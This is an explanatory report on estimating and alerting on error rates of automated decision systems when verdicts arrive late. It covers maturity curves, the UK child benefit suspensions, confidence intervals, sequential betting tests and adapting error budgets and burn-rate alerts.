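The insurer can't distinguish a rise in errors from a change in speed using the early count alone. Recording when customers file appeals, as well as when staff decide them, helps somewhat because a growing number of undecided appeals will reveal a backlog. Fitting the curve only to recent data, as the mpox study did, lets it adapt to new delays, but Johnson and colleagues found that halving the amount of past data made their German projections somewhat worse overall. A random audit of the new vintage avoids customers' delays, although the audit also takes time.

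### Unequal closing speeds

Dividing the errors by the number of closed cases, instead of by all decisions, leaves out decisions that have no verdict yet. This gives the right error rate only if wrong and sound decisions take equally long to close.

Suppose the insurer sends 400 refusals to audit and 20 of them, or 5%, are wrong. Reviewers finish 90% of the correct ones within a month but only half of the wrong ones, because findings of error go to a panel. After a month they have closed 352 cases and found 10 errors, which suggests an error rate of 2.8%, which is too low. The estimate would be too high if reviewers closed the wrong refusals faster than the correct ones.

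Researchers in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic faced the same risk. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* counted four deaths and 25 recoveries among hospital patients in Wuhan by 21 January 2020 and estimated a 14% risk of death. It warned that this estimate would be too high if reported deaths kept rising without a matching rise in reported recoveries. Lipsitch and colleagues add that some survival-analysis methods designed for two possible outcomes also give wrong estimates when one outcome takes longer than the other.

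The remedy is to build separate maturity curves for wrong and sound decisions, and to divide each count by the share from its own curve. In the audit example, 10 ÷ 0.50 gives 20 wrong refusals and 342 ÷ 0.90 gives 380 sound ones, which restores the 5% error rate.

### The UK's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must usually live in the UK. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended 23,794 claims because travel data suggested that the claimants had left the country. Most of these claimants turned out to be eligible. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

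HMRC told the investigators that staff, not software, made the suspensions. It also told Parliament that it makes no automated decisions to end entitlement, in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The case still poses the problem of late evidence, because HMRC acted on thousands of data matches before it learned which were wrong.

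HMRC had tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before it contacted anyone, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the person still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible. When it expanded the exercise in 2025, the experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC considered the employment check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, so people with UK jobs lost their payments and then had to prove they were eligible. The travel data also covered five years instead of one. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

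The data covered only flights and recorded intended journeys, including some that people had cancelled. Someone who flew abroad and returned by ferry could appear to have emigrated. In Northern Ireland, people who had flown out of Belfast often came home through Dublin and across the land border. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 suspended claimants in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible. An HMRC director suggested to the committee that the pilot had missed the problem because it included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The 744 eligible claimants were only about 5% of all the eligible people whose payments HMRC suspended, so most of the wrongly suspended claimants were elsewhere.

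Telephone calls offered an early proxy signal, a kind of evidence discussed in a later section. The National Audit Office divided each week's calls by the number of active enquiries. The result was 10% in one August week, when HMRC had only 871 active enquiries, then 4% in mid-September and 13% in the week beginning 29 September. Young cases again explain part of the mid-September fall, because HMRC had just increased its new enquiries from 268 to 1,438 a week and many of the new claimants had probably not yet read their letters. Dividing each week's calls by the previous week's active enquiries crudely adjusts for this delay. It gives 8% in mid-September, 13% a week later and 22% at the end of the month, clearly above anything in August. The adjusted figures give a clearer warning than the original ones, although calls don't measure errors, since ineligible people also phone.

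HMRC had expected more calls as the exercise grew, and complaints about child benefit in general did not increase. It recognised the need to act around the middle of October, as calls, media reports and questions from members of Parliament built up. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month, which spared more than 14,000 other people already flagged in the data from immediate suspension.

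HMRC also changed how it handled the open cases. It ran a simplified employment check on all of them and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. Both changes helped resolve eligible people's cases quickly. HMRC gave people four more weeks to respond, so it had to wait longer before closing the cases of those who did not reply, many of whom had left the country.

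### How the reported figures changed

Over the following months, HMRC and ministers reported very different shares of eligible claimants. The first column below comes from what they told Parliament at the time, including the minister Tomlinson's written answer, *Child Benefit* (2025). The other two columns use the corrected counts Marks published in September 2026.

| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, as corrected | Eligible among closed cases, as corrected |
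|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 (11%) | 81% |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 92% |
| 31 December 2025 | 17,048 (72%) | 12,800 (54%) | 92% |
| January 2026 | – | 13,100 (55%) | 73% |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 (58%) | 59% |
| 27 July 2026 | – | 14,400 (61%) | 61% |

The 15% at the end of October was a poor guide to how many suspensions were wrong, because HMRC had opened about three-fifths of the enquiries in the preceding four weeks and claimants had a month to reply. The jump in November came partly from the mass employment check and the telephone confirmations. These changes sped up the discovery of eligible claimants, so a maturity curve from the pilot would have failed here.

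The closed cases, by contrast, overstated the share of claimants who were eligible. According to the National Audit Office, by the end of December HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries that would find the claimant eligible but only 10% of those that would find the claimant ineligible. As a result, 92% of the cases closed by then were eligible on the corrected counts, compared with a final share of about 60%. The counts HMRC first reported, 17,048 eligible and 1,109 ineligible, gave a share of 94%. The share fell quickly in January and February, when HMRC closed thousands of cases as ineligible.

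With hindsight, separate maturity curves for eligible and ineligible cases would have corrected this. Dividing December's corrected count of 12,800 eligible cases by 0.93, the share of eligible cases closed by then, gives about 13,800. Dividing the 1,000 ineligible cases by their share, 0.10, gives 10,000. That puts the eligible share of all cases at 58%. But the 0.93 and 0.10 come from the same cases and became known only after nearly all of them had closed. HMRC did not hold the data to tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment.

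People who followed the case misread the interim figures in both directions. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, a news report on the November figures, stated that HMRC had wrongly targeted 63% of the parents and had found only 4.3% to be ineligible. The share found ineligible eventually rose to 39%. The 63% was close to the final share only because two errors cancelled out, as the count included too many eligible cases while many eligible people were still waiting for a verdict.

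The reported share of claimants confirmed as eligible fell from 72% in December to 58% in March because of faulty records. Late evidence can't explain the fall, since more verdicts should only have added to the number confirmed. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had counted cases it had assessed for risk but never opened. Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake in January. If 72% of claimants were already confirmed as eligible, at most 28% could turn out to be ineligible, but Marks told the Treasury Committee at the same hearing that he expected the ineligible share to settle between 30% and 50%, as it later did.

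The National Audit Office found that, as of April 2026, 59% of cases were eligible, 38% were ineligible and the rest were unresolved. The 59% may overstate the share of wrong suspensions, because HMRC accepted confirmation by telephone. The auditors thought it likely that this made eligibility easier to establish, and HMRC acknowledged that the simplified employment check favoured claimants. In the pilot, where the checks were stricter, 46% of the matches had turned out to be eligible or had dropped out at the employment check, so part of the increase to 59% may reflect easier proof. The figure may also be too low, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. The Detail describes a mother in Yorkshire who took HMRC's letter for a scam and ignored it until her money stopped. Between February and July the number of ineligible cases fell from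 9,600 to 9,300, as some people successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with at most 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the employment check at the start, added sea and rail journeys to the data and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now had at least a month to respond before HMRC suspended their payments, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April and later returned the exercise to normal operation.

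By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reported that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and took this to mean that the exercise was still finding many ineligible claims. But only about 16% of the new cases had closed, while the first rollout was almost complete. People who don't reply now have at least two months before HMRC ends their claim, so ineligible cases may again be closing more slowly than eligible ones. If so, their final share would be higher than half. The closing speeds from 2025 can't show whether this is happening, because HMRC has since changed both the checks and the deadlines.

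## How certain must the evidence be before a class is restricted?

The estimated error rate for the insurer's refusals can be above the 2% limit even when the true rate isn't, because the estimate comes from a sample. Suppose reviewers audit 100 randomly chosen refusals and find 4 wrong. The estimate is 4%, but if the true rate were exactly 2%, about one such sample in seven would still contain 4 or more errors. The insurer needs to know how far the true rate could plausibly be from the estimate, and what to do when the sample is too small to tell whether the true rate is above 2%.

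### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest version, the estimate plus or minus a margin, works poorly when errors are rare and can even include negative rates. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p is the share of n audited refusals that were wrong, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

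interval = (p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 4 errors in 100 audits, this gives an interval of (0.0592 ± 0.0429) ÷ 1.038, or about 1.6% to 9.8%. For 12 errors in 300 audits, the estimated error rate is still 4%, but the interval narrows to between 2.3% and 6.9%. The 2% limit lies within the first interval but below the second.

The number of audits the insurer needs depends on how close the class's observed rate is to the limit. For an observed rate p, the limit L falls outside the Wilson interval once the number of audits n exceeds z²L(1 − L) ÷ (p − L)². With a 2% limit and an observed rate of 5%, 84 audits are enough. An observed rate of 3% requires about 750, and 2.5% requires about 3,000, because halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number of audits. At 20 verdicts a day, 3,000 audits take five months.

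When n audits find no errors, the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the true error rate at about 3/n. The rule works because a class with a true error rate q produces n sound refusals in a row with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is close to 3/n. After 100 audits without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To bring the bound down to 2%, the insurer needs about 150 audits if none finds an error and about 240 if one does. A sound class will often fail such a test, since even with a true rate of 1.5% it has only a 10% chance of getting through 150 audits without an error.

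### Proof of failure or proof of safety

The insurer could restrict the class only when the lower bound of the interval exceeds 2%. This is a proof-of-failure rule, since the class keeps running until the evidence shows a breach. Under a proof-of-safety rule, the insurer restricts the class whenever the upper bound exceeds 2%, so the class runs only while the evidence shows it is within the limit.

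| Errors found | 95% interval | Proof-of-failure rule | Proof-of-safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 audits | 1.6% to 9.8% | Keep running | Restrict |
| 12 in 300 audits | 2.3% to 6.9% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 2 in 400 audits | 0.1% to 1.8% | Keep running | Keep running |

The rules give different results only when the sample is inconclusive, which is common when evidence arrives late. Requiring proof of failure before restricting a class suits decisions that the insurer can easily reverse, especially if the fallback is slow or makes many errors. Requiring proof of safety to keep a class automated suits decisions that could cause irreversible harm, such as refusing urgent treatment, provided that a workable fallback exists. A later section compares the consequences of the two mistakes.

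Proof of safety is a demanding standard. Even after 400 audits, a class with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail it about three times in four. A new class would start restricted, because without any audits the upper bound on its error rate is 100%.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes software that manages a deployed model under a proof-of-safety rule. The software requests verdicts on a random sample of recent decisions and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the model stops deciding and hands cases over. On a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, the software had no safety violations, compared with 7 without the bound and 46 for a system that only raised alarms. Its operating cost was about a third higher than without the bound. It took 20 steps to detect problems, compared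 with 19 without the bound, so the benefit came from handing cases over while safety was in doubt. The error limit in these tests was 20%, which is much easier to certify with a small sample than the insurer's 2%.

Proof of safety also goes out of date. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that a test can establish lasting safety only if the data never change. Evidence that last month's refusals were within the limit doesn't guarantee that today's are, which is why Deng adds a margin for the age of the evidence. Old evidence of a breach at least gives the insurer a reason to investigate.

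The insurer could collect evidence for both conclusions at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests a claim on the model's side and a rival claim on the auditor's side, and stops as soon as the data reject either. Since at most one of the claims can be true, running both tests doesn't require a stricter threshold for each. The insurer would still have to decide what the class may do until one of the tests finishes. It might, for example, require human approval.

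### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Each time the insurer calculates a 95% interval from a new sample, there is a 5% chance that the interval misses the true rate and a 2.5% chance that it lies entirely above it. If the true rate is exactly 2% and the insurer draws a new sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm under the proof-of-failure rule is 1 − 0.975^12, or 26%, in a year and 60% over three years.

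*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) used simulations of a mortgage model to calculate a separate 95% interval for each of 36 months. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of runs. Errors can also accumulate when an organisation reapproves a system after each update. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) calculates that if each of 100 independent approvals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%.

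Adding new audits to the old ones, instead of starting a new sample each month, slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a lower bound with a permitted error of 10%. The bound was wrong in no more than 10% of runs when they checked it once at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had ever been wrong soon exceeded 10%. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, an insurer that keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval will eventually see a false alarm.

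One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. With 36 planned checks and a total of 5%, each check gets about 0.14%. In Xu's simulations, dividing the error this way gave intervals about as narrow as those from more sophisticated methods. But the insurer has to know the number of checks in advance. Xu also tried formulas that allow unlimited checks by giving each a smaller share than the last. After 240 checks, these formulas gave intervals more than a third wider than those of a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid no matter how often it is checked.

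### Sequential tests and confidence sequences

A sequential test lets the insurer check after every verdict and stop at any time, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that this is a much stronger requirement than a classical test meets, because the stopping time can depend on the data.

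Many such tests work like a gambler's account. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each audit that the error rate is above 2%. After each verdict, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (result − 0.02))

The result is 1 for a wrong refusal and 0 for a sound one, and the gambler must choose the stake before seeing it. With a stake of 1.5, a wrong refusal multiplies the wealth by 2.47 and a sound one by 0.97. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.47 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The insurer can therefore restrict the class when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

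After 4 errors in 100 audits, the wealth is about 2. After 12 in 300, it is about 8, still too low for an alarm. If errors continue at 4%, it reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 430 audits. The ordinary interval would exclude an error rate of 2% after about 190. The wealth test needs more audits because it allows the insurer to check every day.

A confidence sequence comes from running the same test for every possible error rate. At any moment, it contains the rates for which the gambler's money has not yet reached 20. It is wider than an ordinary interval from the same data, but the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

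### The Podkopaev and Ramdas procedure

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect when a deployed model has become meaningfully worse than it was at launch. The user chooses a tolerance and a total false-alarm probability, and usually gives half of that probability to each of two bounds. Applied to the insurer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Audit a fixed sample from before launch and calculate an upper bound on the original error rate.
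2. Add the tolerance to this bound to set the alarm line.
3. As verdicts on live refusals arrive, update a lower bound on the current error rate, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound rises above the line.

Suppose the insurer found 12 errors in 1,000 refusals before launch, an estimated rate of 1.2% with an upper bound of 2.1%. Adding a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points to the upper bound puts the alarm line at 2.6%. The class's error rate could then stay above the insurer's 2% limit indefinitely without setting off the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed line, which suits the insurer better because the 2% limit doesn't depend on how well the system did at launch.

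The alarm goes off when errors increase, not when the data change in other ways. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, though it would trouble a person least. Some of the others were clearly visible but barely reduced accuracy. Likewise, a change in the insurer's mix of claims would not set off the alarm unless refusals became less accurate.

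The procedure can use verdicts that arrive late, one at a time or in batches. The delay doesn't increase false alarms as long as the verdicts that have arrived are typical of those still to come. Dubey and Huo prove a guarantee with late verdicts when the system stays unchanged. They treat cases that the operator decides in advance not to audit as bets of zero.

But no method can react to verdicts that haven't arrived. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a simple detector that fired when a model's precision fell by more than 5% from its starting level. It fired soon after the decline began when labels were instant, and several steps later when they were a week late. When labels were a month late, it never fired during the simulation, which covered about 33 days.

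A long record of few errors can hide a recent problem. When the error rate may change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas track its average since monitoring began. Suppose the insurer has collected 6,000 verdicts over ten months with an error rate of 1.5%, and the rate then jumps to 5%. The average will not reach 2% until another 1,000 verdicts have arrived, which takes 50 days on top of the three-week lag, and the lower bound will cross the limit even later.

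### Detecting a breach under unknown shift

Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead of the average since the start, and make no assumption about how the data may change. They use the betting test described above but adjust the stake as evidence arrives. The gambler bets nothing while the average of past results is below the limit and bets more when the average is well above it. They can average only recent results so that older ones don't keep the stake low.

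They set both the error limit and the permitted false-alarm probability at 10% and repeated each experiment 50 times. In one, a system had to flag images unlike those it was trained on, and such images gradually became more common. The experiment covered about a hundred possible thresholds for flagging an image, each with its own test. For comparison, the researchers also raised an alarm whenever the observed average exceeded 10%, with no allowance for chance. The table gives the results for a window of 50 time steps:

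| Labels per step | Method | Average detection delay | Thresholds with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed average | 77 steps | 71% |
| 1 | Betting test | 349 steps | 0% |
| 50 | Observed average | 74 steps | 0% |
| 50 | Betting test | 131 steps | 0% |

With one label per step, the observed average was faster than the betting test mainly because it exceeded the permitted rate of false alarms. With 50 labels per step, it was still faster and stayed within that rate, so the betting test's guarantee added delay with little visible benefit. When the unfamiliar images appeared all at once, the betting test was faster, taking 91 steps against 104 with one label per step and no window. The guarantee therefore adds the most delay when changes are gradual and labels are scarce.

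The betting test also kept false alarms within the limit on satellite images from later years than the training data and on readings from a ship's deteriorating turbine. In all these experiments, each label was available immediately after the decision, so the insurer would have to add its evidence lag to any detection delay measured in them.

### Average time to false alarm

A test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% can be slow to notice a problem that starts late. If the insurer keeps the stake at 1.5 and the error rate is 1.5%, the gambler's wealth typically falls to about 0.00005 after a month of 600 verdicts. If the rate then jumps to 5%, it takes about 800 more verdicts for the wealth to reach 20, compared with about 200 for a test that began when the rate jumped.

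The insurer could start a new test every day, keep the old ones running and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. One test will then have started close to the jump. But each new test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the total chance no longer stays below 5%. The usual measure for such a system is the average time to false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result that this average is at least 1/δ periods, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. With daily tests and a threshold of 20, δ is 0.05 and the guaranteed average is 20 days. With monthly tests, the same threshold guarantees an average of 20 months. To guarantee an average of a year with daily tests, the insurer needs a threshold of 365. At an error rate of 5%, this adds about 180 verdicts, or nine days, to the detection delay. The threshold is 18 times as high, but the delay only about doubles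 because the wealth grows exponentially.

Xu tested several such alarms on mortgages from the US company Freddie Mac, using models that predicted which borrowers would repay early, usually by refinancing. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, but the model may still rank them correctly. Xu therefore used one alarm for the overall number of early repayments and others for the calibration slope, which shows how strongly the scores relate to what borrowers do. The data covered 1.3 million loans, and Xu set aside the months from January 2016 to August 2025 for a final test.

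In that test, the alarm for the overall number went off in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. An alarm for the slope falling below an acceptable minimum never went off for either model. An alarm for any change in the slope went off for the unchanged model in April 2018, although that model's estimated slope over the whole period remained well above the minimum. A change alarm can therefore be correct without showing that a limit has been breached. For example, if the insurer's error rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, a change alarm might go off while the class was still well within its limit.

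The guaranteed average is also a poor guide to how often an alarm will go off in practice. Two of Xu's slope alarms had the same guaranteed average of at least 20 months. In simulated 144-month runs with a constant slope, the alarm designed to detect any change gave a false alarm in 5% to 9% of runs. The other, which added up evidence from tests started in every month, gave one in about half of the runs when the slope was exactly at the minimum. Xu had to raise its threshold to bring this down to about 5%. The insurer could also simulate its alarm on past volumes before choosing a threshold.

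The stricter threshold made the alarm slow. In a simulation where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, well below the acceptable minimum, the median delay was 45 months. A more conventional detector took 16 months, but it went off in 81% of runs where only the overall number of repayments had changed, and in nearly all runs where the slope fell but stayed acceptable. Before the study, Xu had set a target of at most half the delay of the best alternative, and the method missed it.

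### Errors that no interval corrects

An interval measures only the uncertainty that comes from auditing a sample instead of every refusal. If the sample is biased, making it larger only narrows the interval around the wrong error rate. In the earlier example, the insurer overturned 2,000 of 4,000 appealed refusals. The 95% interval is 48.5% to 51.5%, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate among the 96,000 refusals that were not appealed.

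An ordinary confidence interval also doesn't account for errors that have yet to surface. The two-week-old vintage in the previous section has 138 known errors among 23,000 refusals, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 0.7%, but its projected final rate is 2.0%. An interval for the projected rate should allow for uncertainty in both the count and the maturity curve. Using a confidence sequence doesn't help, because it will be too low at every check if it is calculated from cases whose errors may not have surfaced yet.

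Reviewers' mistakes can push an interval above the limit. The reviewer described earlier misses 10% of wrong refusals and condemns 2% of sound ones, so a class with a true error rate of 2% appears to have a rate of about 3.8%. With 113 apparent errors in 3,000 audits, the interval is 3.1% to 4.5%, and both rules would restrict a class that is exactly at its limit. If the insurer knows how often its reviewers make each mistake, it can correct the measured rate:

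corrected rate = (measured rate − share of sound refusals condemned) ÷ (1 − share of wrong refusals missed − share of sound refusals condemned)

Here, the corrected error rate is (0.0376 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or 2.0%, with an interval of 1.3% to 2.9%. Even this interval is too narrow if the insurer has only estimated the reviewers' error rates. If the reviewers wrongly marked 1% of sound refusals as errors instead of 2%, the same audit would imply a true error rate of 3.1%.

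## How do error budgets and burn-rate alerts work when errors are reported late?

Error rates of 2.5% and 10% both exceed the insurer's 2% limit, but at 10% wrong refusals accumulate four times as fast. An error budget turns the limit into a number of errors that the insurer tolerates over a set period, and the burn rate measures how quickly the system uses up that budget. Google's engineers developed this method for online services, where a failed request usually shows up within seconds. The insurer learns of a wrong refusal weeks later, so it has to change much of the method.

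### Google's method

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the share of requests that succeed. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target and 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, which may fail 1,000 of them. The burn rate compares actual failures with this allowance:

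burn rate = error rate ÷ error rate the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period, and at 2 it lasts half as long. If every request fails, a service with a 99.9% target has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up its 30-day budget in 43 minutes.

The simplest alert goes off whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes exceeds 0.1%. Google advises against this because the alert could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Averaging over 36 hours reduces the number of alerts, but the alert can stay on for another 36 hours after a total outage. Waiting until the error rate has been high for a full hour is no better, because a total outage would use 140% of the monthly error budget in that hour.

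Google's recommended alerts depend on how much of the budget a problem has spent. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a burn rate of 1 spends 1/720 of the budget each hour. To spend 2% in one hour, a service must burn its budget 0.02 × 720 = 14.4 times as fast. The other thresholds come from the same formula:

threshold = share of budget spent × budget period ÷ window

| Long window | Short window | Share of budget spent | Burn-rate threshold | Response |
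|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 14.4 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 6 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 3 | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 1 | Open a ticket |

An alert goes off only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both windows. The long window shows that the problem has spent enough of the budget to matter. The short window, one twelfth as long, shows that errors are still occurring, so the one-hour alert stops about five minutes after a repair instead of an hour later. A severe failure can trigger the one-hour alert well before an hour has passed. *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, which describes SoundCloud's use of these four settings, calculates that a total failure would push the one-hour average over the threshold after 52 seconds.

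### How much budget the lag consumes

The insurer's target is that 98% of refusals are sound, which gives it a budget of 2,000 wrong refusals a month. A true error rate of 10% burns this budget at 5 times the sustainable rate and exhausts it in six days. But evidence takes about 21 days to mature. By then the system has issued 70,000 refusals, of which 7,000 are wrong, so it has spent 3.5 monthly budgets before the first of those errors has mature evidence. In general:

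budgets spent during the lag = burn rate × lag ÷ budget period

Here that is 5 × 21 ÷ 30 = 3.5 monthly budgets. Any burn rate above 30 ÷ 21, or about 1.4, spends more than a full monthly budget during the lag. For the insurer, that means an error rate above about 2.9%. A quarterly budget would lower the figure to about 1.2 budgets, but there would still be 7,000 wrong refusals.

Google describes a similar problem for services with a 99.999% target. A total outage uses up their monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the data. Alerts can't protect such a budget, so engineers have to limit the damage in advance, for instance by releasing a change to 1% of users first. The insurer could let a new version of its model issue only a tenth of the refusals for the first three weeks. If 10% of the new version's refusals were wrong, it would make 700 errors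 during the lag instead of 7,000.

The lag formula gives a minimum, because the insurer also needs time to confirm the problem and act. With five more days to collect 100 audit verdicts and one day to restrict the class, the total rises to 9,000 wrong refusals, or 4.5 budgets. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, uses a similar calculation to rank risks to Google's cloud customers. Brown adds the time to detect a fault to the time to repair it, then multiplies by how often the fault occurs and what share of users it affects. If the insurer expects this fault once every two years, that averages 4,500 wrong refusals a year, or 19% of its annual budget of 24,000. Brown typically treats a single risk as unacceptable if it would use more than 25% of the budget, which this fault would do if it occurred every year. Brown also warns that the inputs are often guesses, so the results aren't precise.

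A lag matters less over a long period. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a method that makes a model more cautious when reported losses exceed a target and less cautious when they fall below it. They prove a limit on the gap between the average loss and the target. One part of that limit is the longest delay plus one, divided by the number of rounds. With daily rounds and a 21-day delay, this part alone is 22 ÷ 30, or 73 percentage points, after a month and 2 points after three years. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the proof gives the insurer no useful assurance about any particular month.

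### Why the standard thresholds do not transfer

Google's thresholds suit services that may fail about one request in a thousand. The insurer tolerates twenty times as many errors, and the same burn rates then correspond to very high error rates:

| Burn-rate threshold | Error rate with a 0.1% budget | Error rate with a 2% budget | Error rate with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 28.8% | 144% (impossible) |
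| 6 | 0.6% | 12% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

If 10% of the insurer's refusals were wrong, the burn rate would be 5 and neither urgent alert would go off. With a 10% budget, the one-hour alert could never go off. Google makes the same point about services with a 90% target, since even a total outage uses only 1.4% of their monthly budget in an hour.

Copying the thresholds can cause this problem with other measures too. *Reimagining Correctness SLOs* (Newman, 2023) proposes targets for systems whose individual decisions nobody can grade, such as automated credit approvals. The alert goes off if the overall approval rate moves too far above or below its expected level. The paper's example is a coin-flipping program that should produce heads 50% of the time, give or take 2 points, and it keeps Google's multipliers. The one-hour alert then needs a deviation of 28.8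 points, 14.4 times the tolerance, so heads would have to fall below 21.2% or rise above 78.8%. If the tolerance were 4 points, the required deviation would be 57.6 points, which is impossible when the expected rate is 50%.

Short windows also contain too few verdicts. The insurer receives 20 audit verdicts a day, less than one an hour. If the only verdict in an hour is that a decision was wrong, the error rate for that hour is 100% and the burn rate is 50. Google warns of the same effect in services with little traffic. If a service with a 99.9% target receives ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and triggers an urgent alert.

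Existing monitoring tools may not support longer windows. According to its documentation, Google Cloud can't base burn-rate alerts on a period of more than 24 hours. Google considers this long enough to detect outages, but wrong refusals take longer to come to light.

### Adapting the budget to late evidence

The insurer should count each error against the budget for the month in which the system issued the refusal, and include errors that it expects to surface later. In the earlier example of four recent weekly vintages, 713 errors had surfaced among 92,000 refusals. The budget for those refusals is 2% of 92,000, or 1,840 errors, so 61% of it appears unused. But the projected total, including errors yet to surface, is also 1,840, which uses the whole budget.

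Software that records only good and bad events can't make this correction. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for AI agents, stores each event as good or bad with a timestamp, and has no category for decisions not yet judged. Its burn-rate formula also appears to be wrong, because it divides the permitted error rate by the number of seconds in the budget period. An agent exactly on target over 30 days would therefore have a burn rate of about 2.6 million instead of 1.

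The lag may vary. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said feedback was "always delayed by at least 2 weeks", and several others said delays could change unpredictably. The insurer should therefore recalculate the lag regularly instead of assuming it is always 21 days.

Windows have to be long enough to contain a useful number of verdicts. The insurer receives about 140 in seven days. If it sets the threshold at a burn rate of 2.5, which is an error rate of 5%, the alert goes off when at least 7 of the 140 refusals were wrong. A class with a true error rate of exactly 2% has about a 2% chance of reaching this in any one week, which would produce about one false alarm a year with weekly checks and more with daily ones. If the true rate jumps from 1.5% to 10%, the alert typically goes off on day 24, about three days after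 the first verdicts on the affected refusals. By then the system has used 4 monthly budgets, 3.5 of them during the lag.

Smaller increases take much longer to confirm. At an error rate of 3%, the burn rate is only 1.5, and it takes about 750 audits to distinguish this rate from the tolerated 2%. Collecting them takes more than five weeks on top of the lag. Over that whole period, including the lag, the class uses about 2.9 monthly budgets, although only a third of those errors are above the tolerated rate. Auditing more decisions each week would shorten the wait.

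The short window also needs to be longer. One twelfth of seven days is 14 hours, which contains only about 12 verdicts, so the insurer might use two days instead. Even then, the short window shows only that errors were still occurring three weeks ago. If the insurer repairs the system today, verdicts on refusals made before the repair will keep the alert on for about three more weeks. The insurer can avoid responding twice to the same fault by recording the repair date and judging later refusals separately.

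Google suggests combining small services that can fail for the same reason, which would give the insurer more verdicts per window. But one part can then fail completely without triggering an alert. Hospital stays account for 2,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly refusals. If all of those were wrong and the error rate elsewhere were 1.5%, the overall error rate would be about 3.5% and the burn rate about 1.7, below the alert threshold of 2.5.

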